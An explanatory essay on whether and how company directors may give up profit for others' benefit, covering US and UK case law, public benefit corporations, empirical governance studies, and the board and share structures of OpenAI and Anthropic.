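When directors decide that shareholders have received enough, a shareholder who wants more can challenge the decision in court. The two best-known American cases concerned cheap cars and free advertisements. The directors lost much of each case, but neither court ordered the company to charge customers more.

### Ford's cheaper cars

In the first case, *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court recorded that the Ford Motor Company had earned about $60 million in the year to July 1916 and held more than $52 million in cash. Henry Ford, who owned 58 per cent of the shares, wanted to cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, roughly double the main factory, and build a plant on the River Rouge to make the company's own iron. He said his ambition was "to employ still more men" and help them build up their lives and homes.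 The company had paid $41 million in special dividends since 1911, on top of a regular dividend of $1.2 million a year, but now put most of its profits into expansion instead.

John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. They had received about $4.1 million in special dividends alone, 410 times the $10,000 they subscribed in 1903. They claimed Ford had told them that shareholders were entitled only to the regular dividend because they had already received more than they invested. Ford denied saying this. The brothers argued that the profits kept in the company also belonged to shareholders, and that the regular dividend returned only about 1 per cent a year on the original investment and those profits combined.

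If the brothers were right about what Ford said, he had an amount in mind that was enough for shareholders but no such limit for the company, which planned to increase production from 500,000 cars to 800,000 the following year.

His plan would not necessarily have reduced profit in the long run. The company had earned about $127 on each car, so an $80 price cut would have left about $47 per car, or about $38 million on 800,000 cars. To earn $60 million again, the company would have had to make each car about $28, or 9 per cent, more cheaply. It had been cutting prices for years, and its annual profit had grown from $4.5 million to $60 million since 1910. Roe (2021) also finds business reasons for Ford's decisions, including a highly profitable monopoly and the need for a lot of cash to build the River Rouge plant. Ford made a similar case in his written answer to the suit, calling lower prices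 a better permanent policy for the company.

The trial judge ordered a dividend of $19.3 million, banned the iron plant and capped the company's total assets, with any earnings above the cap to go to shareholders. Kawaguchi explains that the Supreme Court upheld the dividend but lifted the ban on the plant. The court also rejected the brothers' argument that Michigan's limit on a company's authorised capital stock, by then $50 million, restricted how much the company could own. The judges thought the legislature had been wary of companies that started out very large, but could not have "looked with disfavor upon a profitable corporate existence". Michigan law therefore did not set a point at which the company had earned enough either.

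Lawyers who think directors have a duty to maximise profit often cite the court's remark that a business corporation is "organized and carried on primarily for the profit of the stockholders". But to enforce such a duty, the court would have had to ask whether the cheaper cars and the new plant would raise profit. Rhee (2023) calls the remark gratuitous.

Other lawyers read the case as protecting minority shareholders from a majority owner. Ford controlled the board, and the brothers, who had already tried to sell him their shares, complained that while he held back dividends they could sell them only for less than they were worth. An owner in Ford's position could withhold dividends and then buy the minority's shares cheaply.

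The remedy fits this reading better. It gave the brothers their share of the cash, gave Ford himself about $11 million, and left him free to run the business. But the remark about profit still matters, because a court needs some idea of what shareholders are entitled to expect before it can decide whether a majority has treated a minority unfairly.

### Why judges leave most decisions alone

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts review ordinary decisions under the business judgment rule. Judges presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. They will uphold a decision that has any rational business purpose. A shareholder can overcome the presumption by showing that most of the directors had a personal interest in the decision, did not inform themselves or acted in bad faith. The directors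 must then prove that the decision was entirely fair.

The business judgment rule creates a gap between what directors ought to do and what a court will make them do. Laster (2024), in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, calls the first the standard of conduct and the second the standard of review. Suppose the directors of a bakery chain could charge $4 a loaf but charge $3.50. They ought to choose the price they think will make the company more valuable. A judge will ask only whether a rational person could have thought $3.50 was that price, and the hope of keeping loyal customers is usually enough to meet that test.

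Directors who think their company earns enough profit can often act on that view if they honestly believe that restraint will be profitable in the long run. The same applies to generous wages and gifts to charity. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, argues that people overstate the risk that shareholders will sue directors who put safety or ethics first, because directors have broad discretion if they can plausibly connect such choices to long-term value. Directors who invent the connection are not acting in good faith, but a shareholder would find that hard to prove.

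### craigslist's free advertisements

The directors of craigslist, a website for classified advertisements, made the shareholder's task much easier by openly rejecting the goal of maximising profit. Chandler (2010), in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, describes a company with about 34 employees that ran the most widely used site of its kind in the United States. Nearly all its advertisements were free. It charged only for job postings in some cities and apartment listings in New York, and these fees apparently brought in more than it needed.

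In 2004 the auction company eBay bought 28.4 per cent of craigslist. The other two shareholders were craigslist's founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, James Buckmaster, who each received $8 million as part of the deal. The agreement allowed eBay to compete with craigslist, though eBay would lose certain rights if it did. When eBay launched a rival site in 2007, Newmark and Buckmaster, who controlled the board, responded with three measures.

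| Measure | Effect on eBay | What the directors had to show | Chandler's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rights plan, or "poison pill" | It could not buy more shares or sell its whole stake to one buyer | A reasonable response to a genuine threat | Cancelled |
| A staggered board, with one of the three seats up for election each year | It could no longer be sure of electing a director | A rational business purpose | Upheld |
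| One new share for every five on which a shareholder gave craigslist first refusal | It declined, and its stake fell to 24.9 per cent | Entire fairness | Cancelled |

The staggered board kept eBay from electing a director by opening one seat at a time instead of three. Under craigslist's voting system, a shareholder had one vote per share for each open seat and could give all of them to one candidate. eBay held 28.4 of every 100 shares, so with three seats open it could give one candidate 85.2 votes, while the other two shareholders could give each of three candidates only 71.6. With one seat open, eBay would lose by 71.6 to 28.4. Chandler upheld the staggered board because the directors had a rational reason to keep a competitor from hearing confidential discussions.

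Newmark and Buckmaster defended the rights plan as protecting craigslist's culture of public service. They feared that after their deaths eBay might buy control from their heirs and start charging for more of the site. Chandler found that they had really adopted the plan to punish eBay. He also held that they could not use it to defend a policy that "specifically, clearly, and admittedly" did not seek to maximise the company's economic value for its stockholders. He reasoned that by choosing a for-profit corporation and taking eBay's money, they had accepted obligations to stockholders.

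Chandler did not strike down the free listings. The case was about the three measures, and eBay had not asked him to make craigslist charge more. He suggested that free listings helped the business by attracting the users whom employers and New York brokers pay to reach. He added that nobody could have objected if Newmark and Buckmaster had been the only shareholders affected.

The case is better evidence than *Dodge v. Ford* for a duty to pursue shareholder value, because Chandler relied on that duty as one of his grounds for cancelling the rights plan. But he applied a stricter test than the business judgment rule, because directors can use a rights plan to entrench themselves. Under the ordinary rule, craigslist's directors could probably have kept giving away advertisements as long as they said it was good for business.

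### When a company is for sale

Directors have much less freedom when they sell control of a company for cash. In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), the Delaware Supreme Court held that once a company's sale is inevitable, its directors must seek the best price for the stockholders. As Chandler quotes the decision, directors may consider other groups only if there are "rationally related benefits accruing to the stockholders".

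Suppose one bidder offers $50 a share for a website and plans to charge for every advertisement, while another offers $45 and promises to keep advertisements free. If the directors keep the company independent, they can argue that free advertisements will make it more valuable later. But in a cash sale they have to take the $50, because the stockholders will no longer own any of the company when that benefit arrives.

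In the Associated Press's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's offer, even if they had distrusted him, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. That may overstate the rule, since Delaware courts let Time's directors turn down a bid in 1989 in favour of their own plan for the company. But a board cannot justify rejecting a high offer merely by saying that its shareholders are already rich enough.

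### Shareholders who also own other companies

James McRitchie, a shareholder of Facebook and Instagram's parent company, Meta, tried to use the duty to shareholders as a reason for restraint. He argued that most of Meta's investors own shares across the whole market, and so lose money if Meta raises its profit by harming the rest of the economy. His complaint cited reports that Meta knew Instagram was worsening some teenage girls' body-image problems. He also contrasted the $5 billion Meta said it had spent on safety with the $44 billion it spent buying back shares in 2021.

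Laster dismissed the case. He held that a company's directors owe their duties to its stockholders as investors in that particular company, and said this was so basic to Delaware law that no court had needed to say it. If the paper mill's shareholders also own the fisheries downstream, the mill's directors therefore have no duty to protect the fisheries on those shareholders' behalf. McRitchie's rule would also have been hard for courts to apply, because directors with most of their wealth in one company would have had a conflict of interest and might have had to prove that their decisions did not harm the economy as a whole.

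The decision is clearer about what directors must do than about what they may do. Orrick's *Delaware Court Affirms Foundational Principle of Directors’ Fiduciary Duties* (2024), by the law firm that defended Meta, describes the duty as maximising the company's long-term value. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) accepts the result but raises the concern that Laster's broad wording casts doubt on choices that boards had always been free to make. Laster did allow founders to use a company's charter to redirect its directors' duties towards diversified shareholders.

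### The British duty

British directors have a similar duty with a longer list of things to consider. Under section 172 of the Companies Act 2006, a director must act in the way she honestly thinks most likely to promote "the success of the company for the benefit of its members as a whole", who are normally the shareholders. In doing so, she must consider the long term, employees, suppliers, customers, the community, the environment, the company's reputation and fairness between members.

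Directors must consider the interests on the list, but those interests do not rank equally with the shareholders'. A director who thinks low prices will help the company last can choose them, as she could in Delaware. She cannot justify them by the customers' savings if she thinks they will only make shareholders poorer. Large companies must report each year on how their directors considered the listed matters, but employees and customers cannot sue to enforce the duty.

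Section 172 also has an exception for companies that exist partly or wholly for something besides their members' benefit. Their directors must pursue that other purpose instead, to the extent that it applies. British founders can therefore give directors a reason to stop short of maximum profit without using a special kind of company.

### The public benefit corporation

Delaware created a separate corporate form for this, the public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. They satisfy this duty if they are informed, have no personal interest in the decision, and choose something that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve.

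In the earlier example, option A gave shareholders 10 and workers 5, while option B gave each group 8. The directors of an ordinary corporation can choose B if they think contented workers will make the company more valuable. The directors of a public benefit corporation can choose B simply because the workers gain more than the shareholders lose. But they can also choose A, because the statute does not set weights for the two groups' interests. It also does not set 8, or any other amount, as enough for shareholders.

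Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and those suing must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. In a listed company worth $100 billion, a 2 per cent stake would be worth $2 billion, so the $2 million threshold makes a suit far more practical. A worker or neighbour who owns no shares cannot sue under the statute, even if the directors have weighed her interests badly.

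The company must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The directors choose the standards by which they measure progress. The statute does not require them to publish the report or have an outsider check it, though the company's charter or bylaws can.

Being a public benefit corporation would have helped craigslist only in part. Newmark and Buckmaster could have openly defended free advertisements as a public benefit, and in a sale they could have weighed that benefit against a higher price. The offer of new shares would still have been legally vulnerable, because the two men were dealing with the company for their own benefit. In March 2025, Delaware made it easier for directors and controlling stockholders to protect such deals from challenge through independent approval, but it did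 not change the balancing duty.

### What a board may do when it thinks profit is sufficient

The firm that can earn at most $1,600 a day illustrates how much legal form matters. Its directors think $1,200 is enough, and the firm can earn that by selling either 60 units at $40 or 20 units at $80.

The directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation or a British company can choose the $40 price if they honestly expect it to win customers who will make the company more valuable. If they instead record that the shareholders have received enough, they give a dissatisfied shareholder her best evidence against them. They can safely give that reason if every shareholder agrees, or if the company has sold shares whose terms already limit what the holders may receive.

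In a public benefit corporation, the directors can say openly that they chose $40 because customers will save money, even if the shareholders never get the other $400 back. The $80 price is much harder to defend because it costs the shareholders just as much and leaves the customers worse off. Unless making fewer units prevents some harm, the directors have no benefit to weigh against the lost profit. The law allows them to give up profit for somebody's benefit, but the belief that $1,200 is enough is not a reason by itself.

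Even the $40 price may not last. Stockholders elect the board of a public benefit corporation, so they can replace the directors with others who would balance the interests differently and charge $1,600. Since 2020 they have also been able to approve turning the company back into an ordinary corporation by a simple majority vote, unless the charter requires more.

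## Whether a firm's stated objective changes what it does

The law lets directors give up some profit for other people's benefit, but seldom requires it. Their choice may depend on what the company has promised, what its managers believe and are paid for, or who holds the votes. Researchers have studied companies where one of these changed, and found that some changes mattered much more than others.

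### Promises to stakeholders

The chief executives who signed the Business Roundtable's statement in 2019 committed their companies to delivering value to all stakeholders. In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) collected more than 600 documents from the 128 American public companies that had signed, and examined the two years after the statement. They reasoned that a company that meant its commitment would change the documents that set its directors' goals.

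Most of the companies that signed the statement and later updated their governance guidelines kept an explicit commitment to put shareholders first, and only one signatory's bylaws made any relevant mention of stakeholders. The companies continued to tie directors' pay to shareholder value, and none tied it to how workers or customers fared. Shareholders of 26 of the companies proposed steps to carry out the statement. All 26 companies opposed the proposals, and most said that signing had not required them to change anything.

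Bebchuk and Tallarita conclude that the companies signed mostly for show. But managers who thought they already treated everyone well would also have said that no change was needed, and a company can raise wages without rewriting its bylaws. In *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023) looked instead at what the signatories did, and they also found no evidence that the companies had put stakeholders at the centre of their business. Luigi Zingales similarly called the statement "a marketing ploy with no real bite" (quoted in Fortune, 2021).

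This evidence supports critics of the stakeholder view who doubt that directors will act on it voluntarily. Nobody outside the companies could enforce this promise, so the evidence shows little about promises that somebody could enforce.

### Permission to bargain for workers

Delaware's *Revlon* rule requires directors to seek the best price in a cash sale, but more than 30 states have constituency statutes, which let directors also consider employees and other stakeholders. In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2022), Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Tallarita examined more than 100 sales to private equity firms under these laws. Such firms buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within several years. Their takeovers often put jobs at risk, so the workers needed protection, and the statutes left directors free to ask for it.

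The directors obtained gains for shareholders, executives and themselves. According to Agenda (2020), in 95 per cent of the sales they negotiated no limit on the buyer's freedom to fire employees. The few protections they obtained for stakeholders were mostly cosmetic.

In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Bebchuk and colleagues accept that some workers and suppliers already had contracts that protected them. The sample also leaves out any board that protected its workers by refusing to sell. But directors who had decided to sell could still have asked the buyer for a year's severance pay in return for a slightly lower price, and very few bargained for anything similar. The legal freedom to consider workers apparently achieves little when the people who have it gain from a higher price.

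### Seats on the board

Workers might do better if they chose some of the directors. In Germany, a supervisory board appoints and dismisses the executives and approves large investments. Until 1994, every German stock corporation, apart from some family-owned ones, had to let its workers elect at least a third of this board. Parliament then abolished the rule for companies with 500 or fewer employees founded on or after 10 August 1994. Older companies were still bound by it and could not avoid it by reincorporating.

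In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) used this cut-off as a natural experiment. They compared companies founded in the two years before it with otherwise similar companies founded in the two years after. As a check, they made the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed.

Worker directors made little difference to pay. The estimated effects ranged from 0.4 to 2.3 per cent, and the main comparisons rule out an increase of more than about 4 per cent. American unions, by contrast, are usually thought to raise their members' wages by 10 to 20 per cent. Neither workers' share of the value their companies produced nor their share of any extra profit rose.

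The result is just as much a problem for opponents of worker directors. Jensen and Meckling predicted in 1979 that workers with a say in running a company would consume its assets, and that investors would then stop supplying capital. In the German data, companies with worker directors had, if anything, more capital, and they produced 2 to 8 per cent more per worker. Their profits were neither higher nor lower.

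One reason for the small effect on pay is that shareholders could always outvote a third of the board. Many German workers could also influence their employers through unions and works councils, elected bodies with a say over matters such as working hours and dismissals. The study mostly covers companies with fewer than 500 employees, and it cannot show what an equal share of the seats would do. Jäger and colleagues cite an older estimate by Jan Svejnar that wages rose by 6 per cent in iron, steel and mining after those industries adopted equal representation in 1951. But he compared average wages across industries, so something else that happened to coal or steel might explain the rise.

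Evidence from other countries is similar. Jäger and Schoefer (2026) report in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* that a 1991 Finnish law giving workers a right to representation in firms with at least 150 employees raised wages slightly and productivity by more. Finnish firms and workers negotiate the form of representation, which often amounts to sharing information. A study of large French firms found similarly modest effects, even though French labour relations are more hostile. Comparisons of whole countries before and after ten such reforms found no significant effect on wages or growth, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

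### Managers trained to put shareholders first

Changing the person in charge seems to matter more. Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2025), in *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, studied what happened when companies first appointed a chief executive with a business degree. They compared about 1,300 such companies on American stock markets and 2,366 in Denmark with companies that never had such a chief executive.

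| Change within five years, relative to similar companies | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' pay | 6 per cent lower | 3 per cent lower |
| Workers' share of the value produced | 5 percentage points lower | 3 percentage points lower |
| Profit as a percentage of assets | 1.6 points higher | 1.5 points higher |
| Output, employment and investment | No detectable change | No detectable change |

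At most of the American companies, pay did not fall in dollars but grew more slowly than elsewhere. The American estimate is also imprecise, and the data are consistent with a loss of about 1 to 11 per cent.

A company in trouble might both cut pay and look for a chief executive with business training. But pay at these companies had followed the same path as elsewhere before the appointment, and the results were similar when the previous chief executive had retired or, in Denmark, died. American boards with more business graduates among their outside directors are also more likely to appoint another as chief executive, and Acemoglu and colleagues found much the same effect when they considered only the appointments that this predicted. Such directors might press for lower wages whoever ran the company, though pay had not been drifting down at their companies before the old chief executive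 retired.

Acemoglu and colleagues used export booms as a different kind of test. When demand for a product rises in Germany, a Danish company that already sells it there earns more even if its management has not improved. A 10 per cent rise in value added per worker went with a 1.7 per cent rise in wages under chief executives without business degrees, and no rise under those with them. The two groups behaved alike when exports fell.

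The extra profit therefore seems to have come largely from the workers, since the companies did not produce more. In Cyert and March's terms, the earlier managers had been spending some of the company's slack on wages, and their successors passed it to shareholders. This is evidence for the claim in the stakeholder view that managers can choose how to divide a company's gains, and against the idea that serving shareholders mainly makes companies more productive. A defender of shareholder primacy can reply that the earlier managers were giving away the owners' money.

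Acemoglu and colleagues think business schools taught these managers to value shareholders' returns and to keep costs as low as possible. In the American companies' annual reports, the new chief executives emphasised both ideas more than their predecessors had, so it is hard to tell which one lowered wages. People who choose to study business may also have already been less inclined to share profits with workers. In the 2022 version, Acemoglu, He and le Maire addressed this possibility by studying Danish students whose role models had influenced them to take a business degree, and concluded that the education itself was responsible.

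### Strong incentives where quality is hard to see

An owner who pushes hard for profit can serve customers well if the customers can judge what they are buying and go elsewhere, but nursing home patients, many of them frail or confused, often can do neither. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to patients when private equity firms bought American nursing homes. These firms owned fewer than 1 per cent of skilled nursing homes in 2005 and 9 per cent by 2015 (NBER, *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes*, 2021).

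Comparing death rates directly would be misleading, because nursing homes owned by private equity firms admit healthier patients, who are probably cheaper to look after. Gupta and colleagues used records of individual patients in Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, and relied on the fact that patients tend to choose a home near where they live. A patient may therefore enter a private equity home because it is the closest, whatever her health.

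One study found that private equity ownership of nursing homes raised patient deaths during a stay or in the following 90 days by 11 per cent. If 100 of every 1,000 patients would otherwise have died, about 111 would die under private equity ownership. The homes also employed fewer nurses and complied less well with standards of care. According to NBER's summary, the homes paid higher management fees too.

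Most American nursing homes are run for profit, so the researchers could compare private equity firms with other for-profit owners. They could also separate the effect of private equity from that of belonging to a chain, as Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021) explains. The finding is therefore about a stronger drive for profit, or less time to make it, and does not show that charities run better homes. One of the researchers, Constantine Yannelis, points out in Quartz's *Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates* that homes have little financial incentive to improve care or even keep patients alive.

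The 11 per cent increase applies to patients whose choice of home depended on distance, and others may have fared differently. A working paper version, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, reported a 10 per cent increase, or an estimated 20,150 lives lost over twelve years. The published abstract gives no total of deaths. Private equity firms also bring debt and fees to the homes they buy, so the study cannot separate the effect of the profit motive from the effect of how these firms finance their purchases.

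Friedman's argument assumes that the rules of the game protect people from harmful ways of making money. Nursing homes are a hard case for this argument because the government was already paying for much of the care and inspecting it. The study also supports Tirole's warning that managers neglect what does not affect their pay.

### When pollution paid

Broccardo and colleagues illustrate shareholder voting with the example of DuPont, which used the toxic substance PFOA, also called C8, to make the non-stick coating Teflon. In 1984 DuPont's staff found the chemical in the tap water of communities near a plant in West Virginia. The heads of its business units met that May to choose between giving up PFOA, using it while controlling the pollution, and carrying on as before. They carried on as before, and the company more than doubled its production of PFOA.

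*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) reconstructs the decision from thousands of internal documents that came out in later lawsuits. DuPont's scientists knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. In 1981 they monitored seven babies born to women who worked with it, and two had birth defects. The company moved its female employees away from PFOA but did not warn the neighbours. At the 1984 meeting, the business heads understood that the company's medical and legal departments wanted production to stop.

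To find out whether the decision was good for shareholders, let C be the cost of controlling the pollution, S the penalty if the company is caught, t the number of years before it pays, r the discount rate and p the chance that it ever has to. Polluting is then the cheaper choice if

p × S/(1 + r)ᵗ < C.

DuPont began paying large sums only in 2017, 33 years after the meeting. Shapira and Zingales calculate that $1 billion paid then was worth $100 million in 1984, which implies a discount rate of about 7.2 per cent. Burning the waste would have cost about $19 million, so polluting looked more profitable if the executives thought they had less than a 19 per cent chance of being caught and punished. That threshold is so high mostly because the payments came so late.

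| Years before paying | Value in 1984 of a $1 billion penalty | Polluting pays if the chance of paying is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 million | 1.9 per cent |
| 10 | About $500 million | 3.8 per cent |
| 20 | About $250 million | 7.7 per cent |
| 33 | $100 million | 19 per cent |

Nobody knows what chance the executives had in mind, but Shapira and Zingales find it hard to imagine it was as high as 19 per cent. The public learned about PFOA only because a family of farmers whose cattle had died found a lawyer and sued, which forced DuPont to hand over its files. Local regulators had told the family it was not looking after its animals. A 1976 American law relied on companies to report problems with chemicals already in use, which gave DuPont a reason not to look for any. By the time the story came out, the people who had made the decision had died, retired or escaped mention in the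 press.

About 70,000 people drank the contaminated water. By 2012, doctors had diagnosed 3,500 of them with diseases that an independent panel of scientists linked to PFOA. Broccardo and colleagues estimate that the damage was roughly eighteen times the cost of burning the waste.

This evidence covers only one company, and Shapira and Zingales did the calculation themselves. The documents do not show that anyone at DuPont did the same calculation or consciously decided to harm people. A memo of the 1984 meeting even records a consensus that long exposure to low levels of PFOA was not a health hazard, although the memo left out important facts. Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because it seemed an unlikely offender, with a reputation for treating its stakeholders well and chief executives known as champions of the environment.

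The case is a strong counterexample to the claim that companies serve their shareholders best by treating everyone well, which underlies both the Roundtable's statement and Jensen's "enlightened value maximization". It also supports Hart and Zingales's doubts about relying on the law to deal with harm. Larger penalties might not help much, because although doubling the $1 billion would lower the threshold from 19 to 9.5 per cent, it would also give a company more reason to hide what it knew. Shapira and Zingales prefer measures that bring out information sooner, such as rewards for insiders who expose pollution.

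### Foundations and public benefit corporations as alternatives

Charitable foundations control some large companies in northern Europe. The best known is the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, in which a foundation owns about a quarter of the shares but holds about three-quarters of the votes. The foundation has no shareholders to demand higher returns, so standard theory predicts that nobody will make the managers work hard.

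Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose, in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), found that foundation-owned companies on the Danish stock market did no worse than others. Thomsen and colleagues, in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), found that such companies borrow less, change their managers less often and survive longer. However, founders may be more likely to hand a company to a foundation if it is already sound, so these comparisons cannot show how much the ownership itself contributes.

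Companies that last longer and earn ordinary profits do not necessarily treat people better. Novo Nordisk's foundation acted much like a demanding investor in 2025, when it replaced most of the company's independent directors after the company had lost ground to an American rival in weight-loss drugs.

The American chocolate maker Hershey is a clearer example of control that changed a decision. The company is controlled by a charitable trust that supports a school for poor children. In 2002 the trustees announced that they would sell the company, and its share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop the sale because he thought it would hurt the town of Hershey. The trustees gave up, and the price fell back to $65. In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff (2008) estimated that blocking the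 sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. They considered this a waste and pointed out that the sale would have made the school richer too. They did not estimate the value of what the town kept, which a supporter of the stakeholder view would want to compare with the loss.

Evidence on public benefit corporations is thinner, and most of it concerns their investors and paperwork. Michael Dorff and colleagues (2021), in *The Future or Fancy?*, found that ordinary venture capital firms were willing to invest in them. Such companies can therefore attract funding, but investors may be willing because they expect the legal form to change little. Haskell Murray (2015), in *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, found that fewer than one in ten early benefit corporations, a similar form in other states, had published the reports the law required. Many of these companies were small and new, so the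 finding may reflect inexperience as much as bad faith, but it suggests that nobody was checking whether companies complied.

### Words, incentives and votes

Public statements of purpose made the least difference. The Roundtable's signatories promised to serve all stakeholders but kept the pay and voting arrangements that favoured shareholders. The constituency statutes went further and gave directors legal protection for considering other interests, but directors still had the same personal reasons to prefer a high price. The business graduates' emphasis on shareholder value was associated with a change in conduct. The graduates could set wages, and their boards and shareholders had no reason to stop them.

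Financial incentives had larger effects than stated objectives, mostly in the expected direction. They did the most damage where the people harmed could not see what was happening, as in DuPont's case and probably in the nursing homes. A different statement of purpose would not have changed the sums in the 1984 calculation.

Votes mattered when there were enough of them to decide the outcome. Germany's worker directors held a third of the board seats and had little effect on wages, whereas the Hershey trustees had enough votes to sell the company on their own, and a public official had to stop them. Novo Nordisk's foundation has comparable power but used it to seek better commercial results. Those who control a firm will therefore protect other people only if they want to or if someone else can force them to.

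None of these studies found a company deciding that it had earned enough. The managers without business degrees came closest, since they shared windfalls with workers that they could have kept for shareholders. They were probably settling for less profit than they could get, because profits rose, at least for the first five years, when their successors stopped sharing. But they may have shared to keep good workers and so make more money.

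## Who decides how much profit OpenAI and Anthropic give up

Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic cannot vote out directors who they think are giving up too much profit, as investors in other companies usually can. People the investors did not choose appoint most or all of the board. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) calls such people mission guardians. OpenAI has removed the cap on its investors' returns and Anthropic never had one, so the guardians have no set figure for when investors have received enough.

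### OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Sam Altman

Until October 2025, the directors of OpenAI's non-profit controlled the whole organisation and chose their own successors. They owed loyalty to the charity's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no vote on who sat on the board.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. One of the four, Helen Toner, reportedly told executives that even destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. A charity that exists to make AI safe has no obvious duty to keep an AI company in business, but the investors stood to lose their entire investment.

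More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many also had money at stake, since they would soon be able to sell their equity at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman was chief executive again within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they could not stop the staff from leaving or Microsoft from hiring them.

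### Control after the restructuring

The OpenAI Foundation appoints all the directors of the public benefit corporation and can remove them, although it received only 26 per cent of the shares. The attorneys general of Delaware and California made this control a condition of not opposing the restructuring. They also required the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. The Foundation's safety committee can block a model's release even if the company's own rules would allow it.

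On safety questions, these terms are stricter than a public benefit corporation's ordinary duty to balance interests. If another month of safety testing would cost $1 billion, the directors may not consider that cost when deciding whether to do it. On other questions, such as how much advertising to put in ChatGPT, they still balance profit against the mission.

The Foundation's independence from the company is less certain. At first, all of its directors except the safety committee's chair also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. The attorneys general gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board. The Foundation also gains when OpenAI's value rises. A decision that lowered the company's value by $100 billion would cost a 26 per cent owner $26 billion that it could have spent on charity.

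Few outsiders can enforce the charity's purpose. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued Altman and others for abandoning that purpose. In May 2026 a federal jury in California found against him because he had waited too long to sue. The verdict does not settle whether OpenAI's leaders broke their promises to donors. It leaves the two attorneys general as the main outside check, and they can relax their conditions. In Fortune (2026), Fried says he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to because its structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price.

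OpenAI has not yet tested this structure with public investors. It filed preliminary papers for a listing in June 2026, but in September Altman ruled out a listing that year, citing the risks of AI, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). He also said the company would not rush, according to Estrada's *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on 4 November that the company would probably be ready to list in 2027, as UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says* (2026) reports.

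By December OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait. Its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below its internal forecast for the quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). It had cut the size of its latest funding round and accepted a lower valuation than it wanted. The delay is therefore weak evidence that the board puts safety ahead of money. OpenAI has also committed to spending about $750 billion on computing power by the end of the decade, and investors who cannot vote out its directors can still refuse to put in more money.

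### Anthropic's trust, founders and shareholders

Anthropic deliberately chose who would oversee it, whereas OpenAI's overseers are a legacy of its origins as a charity. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Their expertise is meant to cover AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. One trustee is Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, who Anthropic said was chosen partly for his experience of economic crises. The trustees elect most of the directors who oversee Anthropic's managers, but do not manage the company themselves.

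The founders have a separate source of power. Anthropic divided its shares into five classes before it listed, so that a shareholder's voting power doesn't have to match their financial stake.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial claim on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and staff | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
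| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 per cent of the total on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The Class F share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. Each remaining founder has one vote on how to vote the share, and the majority decides, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four founders who agree can therefore outvote all other shareholders on general matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose.

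The founders own a much smaller share of Anthropic than they control. At the end of September, the seven held about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some stock options, or roughly 9 per cent of the 18.1 billion shares that would exist if everyone with a right to shares received them. If a decision to put the mission first lowered Anthropic's value by $10 billion, the founders' shares would lose about $940 million and everyone else's about $9 billion. Since the founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, each would lose only about $27 million of what they had planned to keep.

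The founders can more easily protect the public at the company's expense when they personally lose little by doing so. But they also bear little of the cost of their mistakes, like Jensen and Meckling's founder, who ordered the grand office once she owned only half the company. In either case the owners can be worse off, and they cannot outvote the founders.

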